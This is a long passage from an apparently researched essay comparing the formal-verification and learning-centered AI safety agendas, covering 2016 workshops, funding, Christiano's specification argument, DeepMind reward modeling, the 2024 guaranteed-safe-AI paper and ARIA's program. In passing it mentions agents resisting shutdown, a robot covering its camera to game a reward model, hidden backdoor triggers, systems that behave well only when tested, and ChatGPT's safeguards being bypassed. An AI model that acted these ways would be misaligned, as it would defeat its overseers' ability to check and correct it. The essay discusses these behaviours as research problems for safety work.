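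Small changes to pixels are still a standard test for verifiers. The winner of the 2026 competition could handle VGGNet-16, a network far larger than any in the table above, but could not answer all of the questions about small vision transformers. Those questions involved pixel changes only an eighth as large as those Gowal's team had allowed on CIFAR-10, and the transformers were not very accurate, so high accuracy and a certificate are still hard to combine.

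The 2026 certificates for GPT-2 apply the same idea to the numbers that represent a text. The specification fits text less well than pictures, because adding the word "not" to a question can change the right answer, while darkening a photograph by 1/255 never changes what it shows.

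## Did the two groups compete for money, people or attention?

There is little sign that the two groups competed for money, people or attention. They sometimes applied to the same funders and spoke at the same events, but there is no known case of one losing a grant, a researcher or an audience to the other. Most of the large sums for verification came from federal agencies, while the learning-centered researchers relied more on philanthropy and on the companies that employed them.

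### The workshop at Carnegie Mellon

Both agendas were represented at the same meeting in June 2016. Carnegie Mellon University and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held a technical workshop on AI safety on June 27 and a public one the next day. The organizers asked how AI researchers, the people who apply AI and the "assurance community" could work together (Carnegie Mellon University, *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). That community is the engineers and researchers who show that systems are safe. The public event was the third of four AI workshops that the White House office co-hosted that year, and the organizers expected all four to contribute to a government report (Spice, *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, 2016).

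Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, presented "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" on the first day, less than a week after Google had announced it. Seshia and colleagues wrote the first version of the Verified AI paper in answer to the workshop's call for white papers, but none of the three is on the speaker list in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016). Other people represented verification. On the second day, Carnegie Mellon University gave learning algorithms and mathematical reasoning a session each, with four speakers in both:

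| Session | Speakers |
| --- | --- |
| AI algorithms and built-in safety | Claire Tomlin (Berkeley), Tom Dietterich (Oregon State), Emma Brunskill (Carnegie Mellon), Michael Littman (Brown) |
| Mathematical models and reasoning | Jeannette Wing (Microsoft), Kathleen Fisher (Tufts), Anupam Datta (Carnegie Mellon), Sarah Loos (Google) |
| Systems and safety engineering | Mike Wagner (Carnegie Mellon), Drew Bagnell (Uber), Reid Simmons (National Science Foundation), Brian Murray (ZF), Doug Schmidt (Vanderbilt) |

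The sessions only partly separated the two groups. Tomlin spoke about algorithms, but Seshia and colleagues cite her research on verifying physical systems. Loos, in the mathematical session, worked at the same company as Amodei.

Funders also took part in the public day. John Launchbury of DARPA and Jason Matheny, who directed the intelligence agencies' research organization IARPA, spoke in its opening session.

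### How the audience reacted

One attendee, who was worried about long-term risks from AI, published selective notes covering both days and warned that they exaggerate how often superintelligence came up.

According to these notes, most talks were about verifying current AI systems and making them reliable, especially in cars and health care. Andrew Moore, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, described random testing and theorem proving as two approaches to safety, and expected verification to be difficult because AI systems can behave in so many ways. Loos warned that proofs could take enormous amounts of computing. Dietterich recommended searching creatively for flaws, much as the Berkeley group's falsifiers do.

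The disagreement the attendee noticed was about how far ahead to look. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute talked about AI systems too advanced for people to understand, and nobody asked him a question in the panel that followed. The audience was amused when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft mentioned superintelligence. The attendee talked to about a dozen people from outside the organizations that work on such risks, and was surprised that almost nobody at the event took long-term safety seriously.

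Amodei and the verification researchers were on the same side of this divide. He described the long-term concerns as extreme versions of accident risk, and said the best way to deal with them was to start with the safety of current systems. The attendee also thought that "Concrete Problems" resembled earlier work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI smarter than people, but had found a much wider audience. If so, the competition for attention was between two groups that both worried about wrong objectives, and had little to do with verification.

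### One grant program for both kinds of research

A year before the workshop, the Future of Life Institute had run the first grant competition for AI safety. It chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, mostly from Elon Musk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. (The institute's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, puts the total at $6.5 million.)

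Four of the projects involved verification or something close to it. The amounts are the ones the institute recommended:

- Stefano Ermon of Stanford, $250,000 for *Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents*. Ermon wanted programs that estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a pedestrian will cross, to give a certificate of how accurate the estimate is.
- André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon, $200,000 for faster verification of cyber-physical systems that use AI. The amount is from *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* (Revathi Kumar, 2016).
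- Alex Aiken of Stanford, $100,813 for *Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems*. Aiken proposed software that writes a program for updating beliefs from data and proves that it follows the laws of probability.
- Ramana Kumar, a doctoral student at Cambridge, $36,750 for using proof software to study agents that reason about themselves. This amount is from *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (Revathi Kumar, 2016), whose author is a different Kumar.

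The four total $587,563, about 8 percent of the $7 million. Ermon's project is borderline because it certifies a calculation rather than the behavior of a system. Without it, the share is about 5 percent.

Learning-centered projects received grants of similar size. Percy Liang of Stanford got $255,160 for *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*, and Daniel Weld of the University of Washington got $200,000 for *Computational Ethics for Probabilistic Planning*, a project on teaching planning programs to recognize harmful side effects. Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, who later co-wrote "Concrete Problems," also won grants. Christiano proposed to study how an AI system could act as a human overseer would have wanted without asking each time, and Steinhardt received $88,050 for a summer program.

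Verification may have received a small share because reviewers preferred other work, or because few verification researchers applied. The list of winners doesn't show which. But the reviewers were clearly open to both sides of the argument about proof. They funded a project at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, which had dismissed mathematical proofs about self-modifying machines in its proposal as "not proving much at all." IDSIA wanted to let such machines make small, reversible changes and keep the ones that worked well in practice. One of its objections to proofs was a logical obstacle to trusting one's own successors, and Kumar received a grant to work on that same obstacle.

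### Can an agent trust its successor's proofs?

Suppose an AI agent wants to replace itself with an improved version, and will do so only if it can prove that the new version is safe. The new version is smarter, so the old one can't predict its actions individually. It knows only that its successor will never act without first proving that the action is safe. To conclude that the actions really are safe, the agent needs a principle of the form

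if T proves φ, then φ is true,

where T is the system of logic that both versions use. A result called Löb's theorem makes this impossible. If T can prove this principle for a statement φ, then T can also prove φ itself. An agent that accepted the principle for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) describes two partial solutions. One is to give each version of an agent a slightly weaker logic than the last. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can trust proofs in T₉₉, its successor can trust proofs in T₉₈, and so on, but after a hundred replacements no weaker logic is left. The other, called model polymorphism, replaces the fixed number with a variable κ, so that an agent using T with index κ + 1 can trust proofs in T with index κ.

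They tried to build an agent of this kind for Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can inspect, reprogram and destroy one another. The agent has two parts. A complicated suggester, which nobody has to trust, proposes an action along with a proof that it is at least as good as a default action. A simple verifier checks the proof and falls back on the default if the proof is wrong. (The design resembles the Simplex technique that the Berkeley group recommended for cars.)

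By January 2017 the team had a partial proof that the design was correct. They estimated that a complete agent would take another four person-years, on top of more than 25 that had gone into the tools it relied on. The Future of Life Institute (2019) reported in March that the team had built much of the necessary infrastructure and had a better idea of what a prototype would require.

The project was small, but it put Kumar, a verification researcher, and MIRI, where Benja Fallenstein worked, on the same problem. Kumar and Fallenstein both used proofs themselves, but at a conference on beneficial AI in Asilomar, California, they said that proofs about AI were "premature" because the specifications were still unclear. They made an exception for reasoning about successors, where they thought formal methods could already help.

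### Where the larger sums came from

Verification researchers did not depend on the Future of Life Institute for money. In September 2016 the National Science Foundation (NSF) gave a team led by Seshia a five-year award for VeHICaL, a project on systems that people and machines control together, according to the TerraSwarm Research Center's *TerraSwarm PIs Sanjit Seshia and Richard Murray Receive NSF "Frontier" Award* (2016). The award record, *VeHICaL* (Seshia, 2018), lists Sastry and Tomlin among the other investigators. Seshia and colleagues acknowledge the award, among other grants, in the 2017 version of their paper. They also thank the TerraSwarm center, which got part of its money from DARPA.

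DARPA's Assured Autonomy program was larger still. HigherGov, a website that tracks government contracts, lists a contract under the program for HRL Laboratories, the team that worked with the Army's off-road vehicle. It was worth almost $10 million when the Pentagon announced it, more than the institute's entire first round, and could rise to $12.6 million. HigherGov reports 34 bids under the same solicitation, so bidders competed for this money, but the record doesn't identify the unsuccessful ones.

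DARPA also funded work on adversarial examples through a separate program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA's *Defense Research Sciences* (2019), a budget document, describes GARD as an extension of an earlier program on machines that keep learning. It attributes the 2020 increase in this part of the budget to an expansion of AI research and does not indicate that GARD took money from verification.

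The grantmaker Open Philanthropy was the main outside funder of the learning-centered group. It had contributed $1,186,000 to the institute's 2015 program, and it later made two much larger grants, one for a new center at Berkeley led by Stuart Russell and one for OpenAI.

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute | 37 teams, both kinds of research | about $7 million | up to three years from 2015 |
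| NSF | VeHICaL | $4.6 million | 2016 to 2021 |
| DARPA | HRL Laboratories, for Assured Autonomy | $10 million | from 2018 |
| DARPA | GARD | $23.3 million, including $17.2 million planned | fiscal years 2019 and 2020 |
| Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.6 million | from 2016 |
| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million | three years from 2017 |

The largest sums in the table came from funders with different purposes. DARPA wanted vehicles that the military could rely on, and Open Philanthropy wanted to reduce the risks from advanced AI. A verification researcher who lost a bid at DARPA would most likely have lost it to another team that promised assurance for vehicles. The rows are not totals for each agenda, because HRL was only one of several Assured Autonomy teams and OpenAI could spend its grant on any of its work, not just safety.

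In at least one case, attention to long-term safety may have increased the funding available to both groups. An NSF program director contacted Russell partly because of the 2015 open letter, according to Open Philanthropy, and Russell argued for including language similar to the institute's in an NSF call for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like him could influence NSF and DARPA more than it had expected. It also suspected a link between the institute's program and a DARPA program on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence for one.

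### The worry about relabeled work

Open Philanthropy reviewed the 2015 grants a year and a half into the projects. By then it had become "somewhat more concerned" that researchers might describe a project as AI safety and then carry on with work they would have done anyway. It named no project or field, so its concern is not evidence against verification in particular.

Platzer's grant shows how hard such a judgment would be. In the first year, his group released the source code of KeYmaera X, a new version of the prover that appears in the stop-sign example. They also made its proof searches faster, developed a way to record proofs so that others could check them, and taught a course with the software. All of this would have been useful without any AI, and they left building models of AI-based systems until the second year. But Platzer had promised to reduce the effort of verification because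 the proof about the aircraft collision avoidance system had taken so much work. Nathan Fulton, who presented the first year's work, also later helped write a study that is plainly about the safety of systems that learn, the one with a logical filter on an agent learning to play Road Runner.

The small size of the grants may also have encouraged relabeling. Many of the three-year projects received about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy thought was less than the cost of one graduate student. A professor would struggle to start a new line of research with that amount but could easily add a safety question to an existing one.

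Amodei, one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers, sat on the panel that judged the proposals. He argued for advancing 11 to the second round, and ten got in. Four of those eventually received grants. Open Philanthropy thought these four would probably have failed without him but did not name them, so the review doesn't show whether he favored machine learning. The panel did approve the grants to Platzer, Aiken and Kumar.

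### People who worked with both groups

Researchers rarely left one group for the other, but several worked with both. The clearest example is Ramana Kumar, who began in proof software, received funding from a program concerned with advanced AI, and by 2017 was using a MIRI email address while holding a position at an Australian research agency. Steinhardt had published on verifying physical systems before he helped write "Concrete Problems." Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley, was an investigator on Seshia's VeHICaL project and also joined Russell's center.

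Steinhardt also organized a workshop called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in New York. In *CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016), he invited papers on how to be confident that a system that has performed well will continue to do so when its inputs are new or come from an attacker. The workshop took place on June 23, four days before the meeting at Carnegie Mellon, with support from the institute's grants. Verification researchers presented at a workshop of the same name the following year, when Seshia and three colleagues described their tests of neural networks for self-driving cars.

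These examples are too few to measure how often people crossed over, but they are evidence against the idea that either group kept the other out. The Berkeley researchers presented at a machine learning conference, and Amodei helped judge a competition in which verification researchers won money.

### What the White House wrote

Both agendas appear in two reports on AI that the White House published in October 2016. The first, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the open problems from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," as MIRI noted in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. It also advises AI developers to learn from the builders of aircraft and power plants how to verify a system and make a case for its safety. The second, a strategic plan for federal research, lists better verification and validation as one research need and long-term safety and alignment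 with human values as another, under the same strategy.

The first report's position on superintelligence was much the same as that of most of the workshop's audience. Its authors thought that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy," because the best preparation was to work on existing safety, security and privacy problems. But they recommended investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

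"Concrete Problems" was probably the better-known of the two papers in Washington. When the White House asked the public for comments, Alex Kozak of X, a research company with the same owner as Google, endorsed all of the paper's five problems by name. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford recommended four research topics, including scalable oversight and reward hacking but not verification. MIRI selected these examples while looking for comments about safety and the long-term future, so they overrepresent people with MIRI's interests. Even in that selection, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society in the United States, took a position closer to the Berkeley approach. It asked the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering that would borrow safety practices from other engineering fields.

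## Why did the two agendas stay largely separate?

The two agendas stayed largely separate mainly because nobody could write a specification for most of the harms that worried the learning-centered researchers. The groups worked together where they could write one, as with adversarial examples. Smaller reasons were the size of modern networks, the groups' focus on different systems (cars or general-purpose agents), and their different standards of evidence.

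### What the two groups wrote about each other in 2016

Amodei and colleagues addressed verification researchers directly in one short paragraph near the end of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," in a list of other communities that work on safety. They called the proofs about the federal aircraft collision avoidance system "impressive and successful," but wrote that this community had not focused much on modern machine learning, "where formal verification is often not feasible." The next entry, about people concerned with superintelligence, including MIRI, contains almost the same complaint. In both entries, they objected to the distance from current machine learning and did not argue that a proof would answer the wrong question.

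The Verified AI paper is dated July 1, 2016, and cites "Concrete Problems" twice. The first citation is in a list of sources on the risks of AI. The second is where Seshia and colleagues explained that their list of principles was not exhaustive and that they wanted to "complement other suggestions." They did not discuss any of the five problems by name. When they discussed controllers that learn within safe limits, a topic close to safe exploration, they cited control engineers.

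So the two groups were polite about each other, and brief. Neither gave a reason why they should work apart.

### How separate were they?

The Verified AI paper has 55 references. Three are about AI safety in general: "Concrete Problems," the 2015 open letter, and an article by Tom Dietterich and Eric Horvitz on concerns about AI. Another ten are about machine learning or AI, including several on adversarial examples. Most of the other 42 are about formal methods and control, and Seshia co-wrote 16 of them.

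Six works from 2016 to 2019 show how each group used the other's research. They are the two founding papers, two papers on filters for learning agents that appeared a month apart, and two later overviews by DeepMind researchers. The other group's research was relevant to all six, so they can't show how often either field cited the other in general.

| Work | Group | Use of the other side's research |
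| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | learning-centered | praised the aircraft proofs, and borrowed from reachability analysis and model repair |
| Seshia and colleagues, 2016 | verification | cited "Concrete Problems" twice without discussing its five problems |
| Saunders and colleagues, 2017 | learning-centered | cited no work on shields |
| Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017 | verification | did not cite "Concrete Problems" |
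| Leike, Krueger and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, 2018 | learning-centered | named formal verification as one of five ways to build trust in an agent |
| Kohli and colleagues, 2019 | both | used verification methods throughout, but did not mention the Berkeley group |

The fifth row needs a qualification. Leike and his co-authors named eight earlier works whose lists of safety problems they built on, and the Verified AI paper was not one of them.

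The pattern continued into 2020. Jeannette Wing, a formal methods researcher, had spoken at the 2016 workshop where Amodei presented "Concrete Problems." In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) listed properties people should want from an AI system, including accuracy, robustness, fairness and transparency, and asked how to verify them. She discussed the Berkeley group's work on specification but did not mention "Concrete Problems" or reward hacking.

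The two groups therefore knew about each other but seldom built on each other's results. Adversarial examples were the exception, and researchers from both groups wrote papers on them together. A good explanation of the separation also has to account for this collaboration.

### Christiano's argument about specification

In February 2018, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems," set out the case against relying on verification, although he hoped to find a way around the obstacles. He wanted a guarantee about the worst case because a powerful system with good average performance could still fail catastrophically and do irreversible damage very quickly. He was mostly concerned with "malign" failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively bad, and less with ordinary incompetence. His goal was a model that never gives an answer its overseer would call catastrophic.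 He hoped the overseer, which judges the model's answers, could be a combination of people and AI that is much smarter than the model.

Testing can't guarantee that a deployed system won't fail. Christiano asked readers to suppose that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, so the 20th would take 12 days and the 30th would take 34 years. The world is much more complicated than any training procedure, so a deployed system would probably fail in ways that testers never found.

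A proof would cover those failures too, and Christiano cited Reluplex and the certificates of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang as examples of the work he had in mind. He saw two obstacles. One was the complexity of the models, which he did not consider fatal. Researchers can train a model to be easier to verify, and they may need to prove only an easy property that the model satisfies by a wide margin.

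The other obstacle was specification, because a verifier needs a mathematical definition of "catastrophic" and nobody has one. Christiano thought this was a "deal-breaker" at first sight, but he then described three possible ways around it.

Suppose researchers train a program C that predicts whether the overseer would object to answer y to question x. A model f then meets the requirement if C predicts no objection to f(x) for every possible x. This moves the difficulty to C, which has to be right about the overseer. But it also makes the problem a little easier, because C is needed only during verification and can be far too slow for everyday use. Verification would let researchers use this slow, reliable model to get a reliable model that is fast enough to deploy.

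**Amplification.** Here the overseer is a person who gets help from AI models, and researchers build up the help in stages:

1. Start with a trusted model of how the person answers simple questions.
2. Train a fast model and verify it against the trusted one.
3. Combine the person's trusted model with several copies of the fast one. Together they can judge harder questions.
4. Train a new fast model, verify it against this combination, and repeat.

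Each stage provides the specification for the next, so researchers need another source only for the first specification. Christiano suggested limiting the first stage to a narrow range of questions or to weaker models. Researchers might even replace the person with a simple, explicit set of rules for reasoning.

Verification aims to show that an adversary can't find an input on which the model behaves badly. There are far too many inputs to check one by one. Many proof methods avoid this by giving the adversary more freedom than it really has. Ehlers's triangles do this for ReLUs by allowing outputs that no input can produce. If the adversary can't cause a violation even with these impossible values, it can't cause one with real values either.

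Christiano proposed doing the same with a catastrophe checker in place of a written specification. Researchers would extend the checker to judge the impossible cases too, then train an adversary against it. He acknowledged that the result would have a subtle statistical meaning and no longer be an ordinary certificate. It is also hard to see how a person could help judge these cases, because someone can say whether a real email is harmful, but an average of two emails may not mean anything.

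Christiano found none of the three satisfactory alone. He thought the problems of specification and complexity might both be overcome, and that the likely result was a partial solution to combine with other methods.

### Would such a specification cost too much to check?

According to a published reply to Christiano, verification could in theory pass guarantees from one model to another, as he proposed, but this would probably take a great deal of work. Most verification methods depend on being able to consult the specification quickly and as often as needed. If the specification is an overseer's judgment, each consultation is slow. If a person needs one minute to judge an answer and the verifier needs a million judgments, the judging would take almost two years without a break. Somebody would also have to extend the judgments to inputs that the overseer never saw.

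Christiano answered that a specification somewhat slower than the model should require only somewhat more computation for verification. The critic replied that the main problem was how often verification would have to consult the specification. A worst-case guarantee would need many times more consultations than training does, and the ratio would grow in more complex environments.

Christiano pointed out that this isn't always true. The safety property might be so easy that even a random model satisfies it, or that any model can satisfy it after a small change, while the useful behavior takes nearly all of the model's capacity to learn. In that case, most of the cost goes into training, and verification may not add much. The critic agreed that cost was not a clear obstruction.

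They did not settle whether avoiding catastrophe is an easy property in this sense. A model that always answers "I don't know" seldom causes a catastrophe, which supports Christiano's view. But a model that gives useful medical advice constantly has to give answers that are close to dangerous ones, so avoiding catastrophe may be as hard as the task itself.

### Learning the objective from people

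Leike's group at DeepMind made the same difficulty the starting point of a research plan in November 2018. They observed that most real tasks have no score, unlike Atari games. The user knows what a good result looks like but may be unable to define it, and some intentions may have no simple definition at all. Their plan has two parts, which run at the same time:

- A reward model learns from the user's feedback to predict how good a result is.
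- An agent learns by trial and error to get a high score from the reward model.

The plan assumes that a model can learn what people want accurately enough, just as networks have learned to tell cats from dogs without a definition of either. It also assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. When a task is too complex for the user to judge unaided, agents trained in earlier rounds would help the user judge the next agent. This procedure resembles Christiano's amplification.

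Leike and colleagues hoped to solve every problem of this type at once, including side effects and agents that resist being switched off. They argued that if there is at least one way to do the task without these faults, a suitable reward function must exist, because a function could reward only that behavior. But this argument shows only that the function exists, and doesn't provide a formula that a verifier could use.

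This leaves formal verification with a supporting role, as one of five ways to increase trust in a finished agent, along with design choices, testing, interpretability and theoretical guarantees. In principle, a verifier could prove that an agent always gets a high score from the learned reward model. But if the model had learned that a floor is clean whenever the camera shows no dirt, the proof would also hold for a robot that covers its camera.

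### How the verification researchers answered

The Berkeley group answered that engineers can usually specify the whole system instead of the network, except in tasks that involve something like the Turing test. Those tasks include conversation and most current uses of language models.

Wing noted more explicitly that some desirable properties, such as transparency and ethical use, "have yet to be formalized or may not be formalizable." Verification can therefore cover only part of what makes a system trustworthy. Other properties may have too many definitions. Researchers have defined fairness in several reasonable ways, for example, and no system can satisfy all of them at once.

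She also explained why a specification must take into account what a network is used for. A dent in a car's side shouldn't change the answer of a network that recognizes cars on the road, but it should change the answer of one that inspects cars in a factory.

Wing writes the usual verification question as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that a system M satisfies property P in environment E. For a learned model she proposes D, M ⊨ P, where D describes the data that the model will meet. The proof doesn't need to cover all possible data, because a network trained on road scenes doesn't have to work on X-rays, so someone has to specify which data it should cover. But D has to describe unseen data, and the obvious assumptions to make about that data are the ones used to build the model. If those assumptions are wrong, both the model and the proof fail. Wing suggests checking D separately with statistical methods,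 or starting with a description simple enough for a person to inspect and then refining it.

Verification researchers therefore largely agreed with Christiano about the obstacle, but they responded to it differently because they could choose systems for which a requirement was easy to write.

The history of joint work supports this explanation. Researchers from both fields spent years on the property "no small change to the input changes the label," which takes one line to write. Nobody could write such a line for side effects or scalable oversight, and there was almost no joint work on either. Safe exploration doesn't fit this pattern, because the dangers in most of the test games were easy to define and the two groups still built their filters independently.

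### Were the networks too large?

Amodei's group gave this reason in 2016, and it was a good one when applied to proofs about the networks themselves. A year later, the best complete verifier could handle networks with 300 ReLUs. Verifiers have improved greatly since then, but language models have grown faster.

Another obstacle was the expense and lower accuracy of certified training. Wong and Kolter's method took far more computing than ordinary training, and Gowal's certified network was much less accurate on photographs. Leike's group wanted safe agents to be no more expensive and no less capable than others, so that developers would have no incentive to build unsafe ones. The group also wanted methods that would keep working as agents improved, and regarded anything else as a stopgap.

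Network size can't fully explain the separation, because many verification tools don't require a proof about a network. A falsifier looks for failures by running the system, a shield checks actions, and an assurance case organizes evidence of any kind. Learning-centered researchers could have used all three on large networks in 2017, but the works in the table show little sign that they did. They had no objection to searching for failures, since they did so with their own adversarial methods.

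### Cars now, general agents later

The two groups also had different kinds of systems in mind. Seshia's group took nearly all of its examples from self-driving cars and cars that share control with a person. The learning-centered researchers wanted methods for agents in general, and by 2018 Leike's group was writing about agents that would outperform people in many areas.

A difference in time horizon mattered less at first. In 2016 Amodei and his co-authors insisted on starting with current systems, as did most people at the Carnegie Mellon workshop, where talk of superintelligence amused the audience. They wanted work that would be useful against both short-term and long-term risks.

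The type of system mattered more. Leike's group listed what makes an agent hard to align: the complexity of its task, the number of ways it can affect the world, and the opportunities for an unacceptable result. A robot arm can affect the world in fewer ways than a program with a web browser, and an agent that chooses music has fewer chances to cause damage than one that cleans a room. The same features make a specification hard to write. A car can do many things, but its worst failures are collisions, which a simulator can detect from the positions of objects. An agent on the internet can cause harm in ways that have no common physical description.

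This explanation therefore depends largely on the first. Verification researchers worked on vehicles partly because they had funding and experience there, but also because people can write down a vehicle's requirements.

### Different venues and standards of evidence

Verification researchers published mostly at conferences on formal methods, programming languages and control, while machine learning researchers published at their own. This probably explains why the two groups working on filters overlooked each other's work in 2017. But researchers who wanted to engage with the other field could do so with little difficulty. The Berkeley researchers presented at a machine learning workshop that year, and Christiano cited Reluplex within a year of its publication.

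The two fields differed more in their standards. In formal methods, a single counterexample refutes a claim, however rare the failure, while machine learning researchers usually compare average scores. Leike's group wrote that complete trust in an agent is neither possible nor necessary, and that it would be enough to show with confidence that new systems are more aligned than current ones. A proof that covers every input to a tiny network doesn't help much with that comparison, but a modest improvement in a large agent does.

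Neither side held strictly to its own standard. The Berkeley researchers called a search for failures "verification" even when it proved nothing, and Christiano wanted guarantees about the worst case. Researchers used to each standard worked together on adversarial examples, where they reported certified error, which combines a proof for each image with an average over the test set. The difference in standards slowed cooperation but did not prevent it when the two sides shared a problem.

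### Joint money in 2023 and a joint paper in 2024

If the lack of a specification was the main obstacle, the groups should have worked together only where they had one or agreed to treat finding one as part of the research, and this is mostly what happened later.

Before 2023, the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy mostly funded different people. For example, the NSF funded Seshia's project and Open Philanthropy funded Russell's center. In 2023 the NSF started a program on safe learning-enabled systems, and Open Philanthropy paid part of the cost. DARPA had already used the term "learning-enabled" for the systems in Assured Autonomy.

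A year later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a common program. Its 17 authors include Seshia, Wing and Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex. They also include Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who had helped write the research priorities of 2015, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had become worried about the risks of advanced AI. The paper brought verification researchers together with people who worried about AI risk, but none of the six machine learning researchers who had written "Concrete Problems", the other agenda of 2016, took part.

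A guaranteed safe system, in their definition, has a quantitative safety guarantee that depends on three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system affects the world. It has to cover every future effect that matters for safety. It also has to represent two kinds of uncertainty, the kind that people can express as a probability and the kind they can't.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. It should reflect how much risk society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
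- A **verifier** shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can check.

These closely resemble the E and Φ of 2016 and the verifier that compares them with S. But the guarantee is more flexible. It can be a proof that holds for all inputs, a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation, or, where neither is possible, an estimate of that limit that approaches the exact value with more computing time.

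Dalrymple and colleagues argued that testing alone would not be enough for powerful AI. OpenAI had tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could hide a trigger for bad behavior in a network so well that finding it would amount to breaking encryption. A system might also recognize that it is being tested and behave well only then.

They compared the situation with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Once engineers understood the theory better, the collapse rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade.

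Theory can also let engineers conclude more from the same test results. If two obstacle detectors each fail once in 1,000 encounters and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in a million. Engineers can calculate this rate without testing a million encounters, but they have to justify the assumption of independence, because two detectors that both fail in fog would fail together much more often.

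### Does the 2024 plan answer the objection?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* only partly answers the question of how to specify safety mathematically. Its example of a safety specification is that an AI system should never do anything that could plausibly cause harm to a person. Stating this mathematically requires definitions of harm and causation. The paper cites theoretical proposals for both but acknowledges that neither is easy to formalize. It suggests using several specifications at once, or a range of candidates with a probability for each, which a program might learn from data.

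Suppose an engineer has three candidate definitions of harm, considers them equally likely to be right, and wants at most a 1 percent chance of violating the right one. An action that certainly violates one of them has a 33 percent chance of being harmful, so the verifier rejects it. This is more cautious than picking one definition, but it doesn't help if all three leave out the same kind of harm.

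The world model is at least as difficult. A few equations of motion were enough for the car at the stop sign, but even such simple models can be wrong, as the cruise control at Vanderbilt showed. An assistant that writes emails affects the world through what the recipients do next, so its world model would have to predict people's behavior. Any proof that relied on this model would be only as reliable as those predictions.

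So the 2024 plan did not remove the deal-breaker Christiano had described. It treated the specification as a research problem alongside the proof. Verification researchers had usually avoided the specification problem by choosing systems with simple requirements. The plan also described powerful AI as the next safety-critical technology after aircraft and nuclear plants, which reduced the old difference in time horizon.

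### Britain's Safeguarded AI program

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, put £59 million into an attempt to build such systems. David Dalrymple, first author on the 2024 paper, started the program, which runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as energy and medicine under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper," a verified system that controls what the AI can do in the world.

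The program had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning, and applications. Dalrymple canceled the machine learning part in November 2025, close to the deadline for proposals. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon acquire most of the skills the program had planned to pay for, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. The £18 million set aside for this part went to the mathematical tools.

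The gatekeeper plan also lost its political basis. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. According to the program's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress has falsified the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available.

Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. ARIA has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the existing ones will finish. One of these, on drug supply chains, began with interviews of more than 80 people in the industry. The main applications are now eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

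This returns to what formal methods do best. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier DARPA program in which seL4 and other verified components withstood expert testers' attacks on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who ran HACMS and spoke in the mathematical reasoning session at Carnegie Mellon in 2016, is now ARIA's chief executive.

Some of the research still spans both agendas. One kind of specification in Ammann's plan limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to its probability if the system had done nothing. Amodei's group had considered almost the same comparison as a remedy for side effects, and had warned that doing nothing isn't always harmless. Another part of the program funds research on how people with different interests could agree on acceptable risks. Leike's group had deliberately excluded the question of whose preferences count from its plan.

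The program also relies on neural certificates to verify systems that contain networks. A certificate is a mathematical function whose existence implies that the system is safe, meaning that it meets its specification. The quantity q in the stop-sign proof played a similar role, and an engineer could derive it from physics. Nobody could find such a function by hand for a network that controls a power grid, but a second network can learn one, and checking it takes far less work than finding it.

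### What cheap proofs change

By 2026 AI could write many of the proofs that used to take experts years. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* why language models suit this work despite their errors. A small, reliable program checks each proof and rejects any invalid one, and the model tries again, so nobody has to trust the model. He expected easier proofs to bring formal verification into ordinary software development, and said he would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code.

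The largest demonstration came in October 2026, when Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether any make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz does this for open-source software. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library.

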